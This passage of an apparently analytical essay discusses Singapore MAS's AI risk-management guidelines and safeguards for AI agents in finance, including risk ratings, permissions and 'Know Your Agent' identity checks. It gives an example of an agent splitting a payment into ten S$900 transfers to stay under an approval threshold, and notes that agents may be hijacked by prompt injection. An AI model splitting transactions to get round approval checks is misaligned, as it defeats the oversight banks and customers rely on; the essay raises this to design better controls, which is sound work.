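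Small firms are also less able to say so. Trade bodies have staff to write consultation letters, and both ASIFMA and the Investment Company Institute (2026), a Washington-based body for the fund industry, sent one. A payments company with one compliance officer may have had no time to write. MAS's report of "strong support" for its approach is believable, but it probably reflects larger firms' views best. A short worked example of an adequate inventory and policy for a 12-person firm would help more than another assurance that the guidelines are proportionate.

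### AI agents

Now suppose the bank replaces its loan system with an AI agent. The agent collects the applicant's documents, confirms the salary with the employer, decides on the loan and pays out the money, all without a loan officer.

Reliance rises from 2 to 3 because the officer is no longer involved. Complexity also rises, because the agent must complete a chain of steps correctly. If it gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 90% of the time. An early error can also affect later steps, as when the agent misreads a salary and then correctly calculates everything else from the wrong number. Impact stays at 3, the top of the scale, but the agent can now lose money before anyone checks its work. With scores of 3, 3 and 3, it is rated high under every method in the earlier table.

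Much of the risk comes from what the bank allows the agent to do. The same model would deserve a lower risk rating if it could only draft recommendations and not make payments. An inventory entry for an agent should therefore record its permissions as well as its purpose. It seems better to require an employee's approval only for steps where a mistake is hard to reverse, such as refusing an applicant or releasing money, because approving every step would remove most of the benefit of using an agent.

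MAS had begun work on agents before it finished the guidelines. In March 2026, it said it would form a workgroup that would cover the risks of agents, among other tasks (MLex, *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions*, 2026). The workgroup was part of BuildFin.ai, a MAS programme that supports the responsible development and use of AI in finance. By 3 July, MAS and industry partners were developing a framework of safeguards under the same programme (Lim, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, 2026).

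The July proposal could mean more safety checks before an AI agent carries out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). These agents review documents, write structured assessments and produce personalised insights in areas such as wealth management and dealing with clients.

A bank can't test an agent before launch in every situation it will meet, but a check before each task can stop a particular action when the agent attempts it. For example, separate software could block an agent from recommending a high-risk fund to a client who has asked for safe investments.

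Such checks also have gaps. If the bank requires approval for any payment above S$1,000, an agent could make ten payments of S$900 without approval. The bank would have to anticipate this and limit the total as well.

The October guidelines, which are separate from the July framework, already cover agents, so firms will have to list and rate their agents like any other AI. Tan reported that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance about agents would be useful. The timing could suit firms, which will still be building their life cycle controls, unless the guidance arrives so late that they have to rebuild those controls.

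In November 2026 MAS turned to agents that act for customers. *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong* (Gan, 2026), delivered on 18 November, named safe transactions by agents as one of three national AI missions for financial services. The other two concern financial crime and lending to small businesses. News of a planned "Know Your Agent" protocol followed a day later. The protocol would help a financial institution establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate, according to *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026). Chia, MAS's managing director, said many institutions had not yet set terms or channels for agents to use their services.

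The rating system does not deal with this problem well, because it starts from the AI that a firm uses, and a customer's agent comes from outside. If an agent asks the bank to move S$5,000, the bank needs to know whose agent it is, whether the customer has allowed it to make payments, and whether this payment is within the customer's limits. Even if the bank confirms all of this, an attacker may have hijacked a genuine agent through a prompt injection, and the agent's identity and mandate would still look valid.
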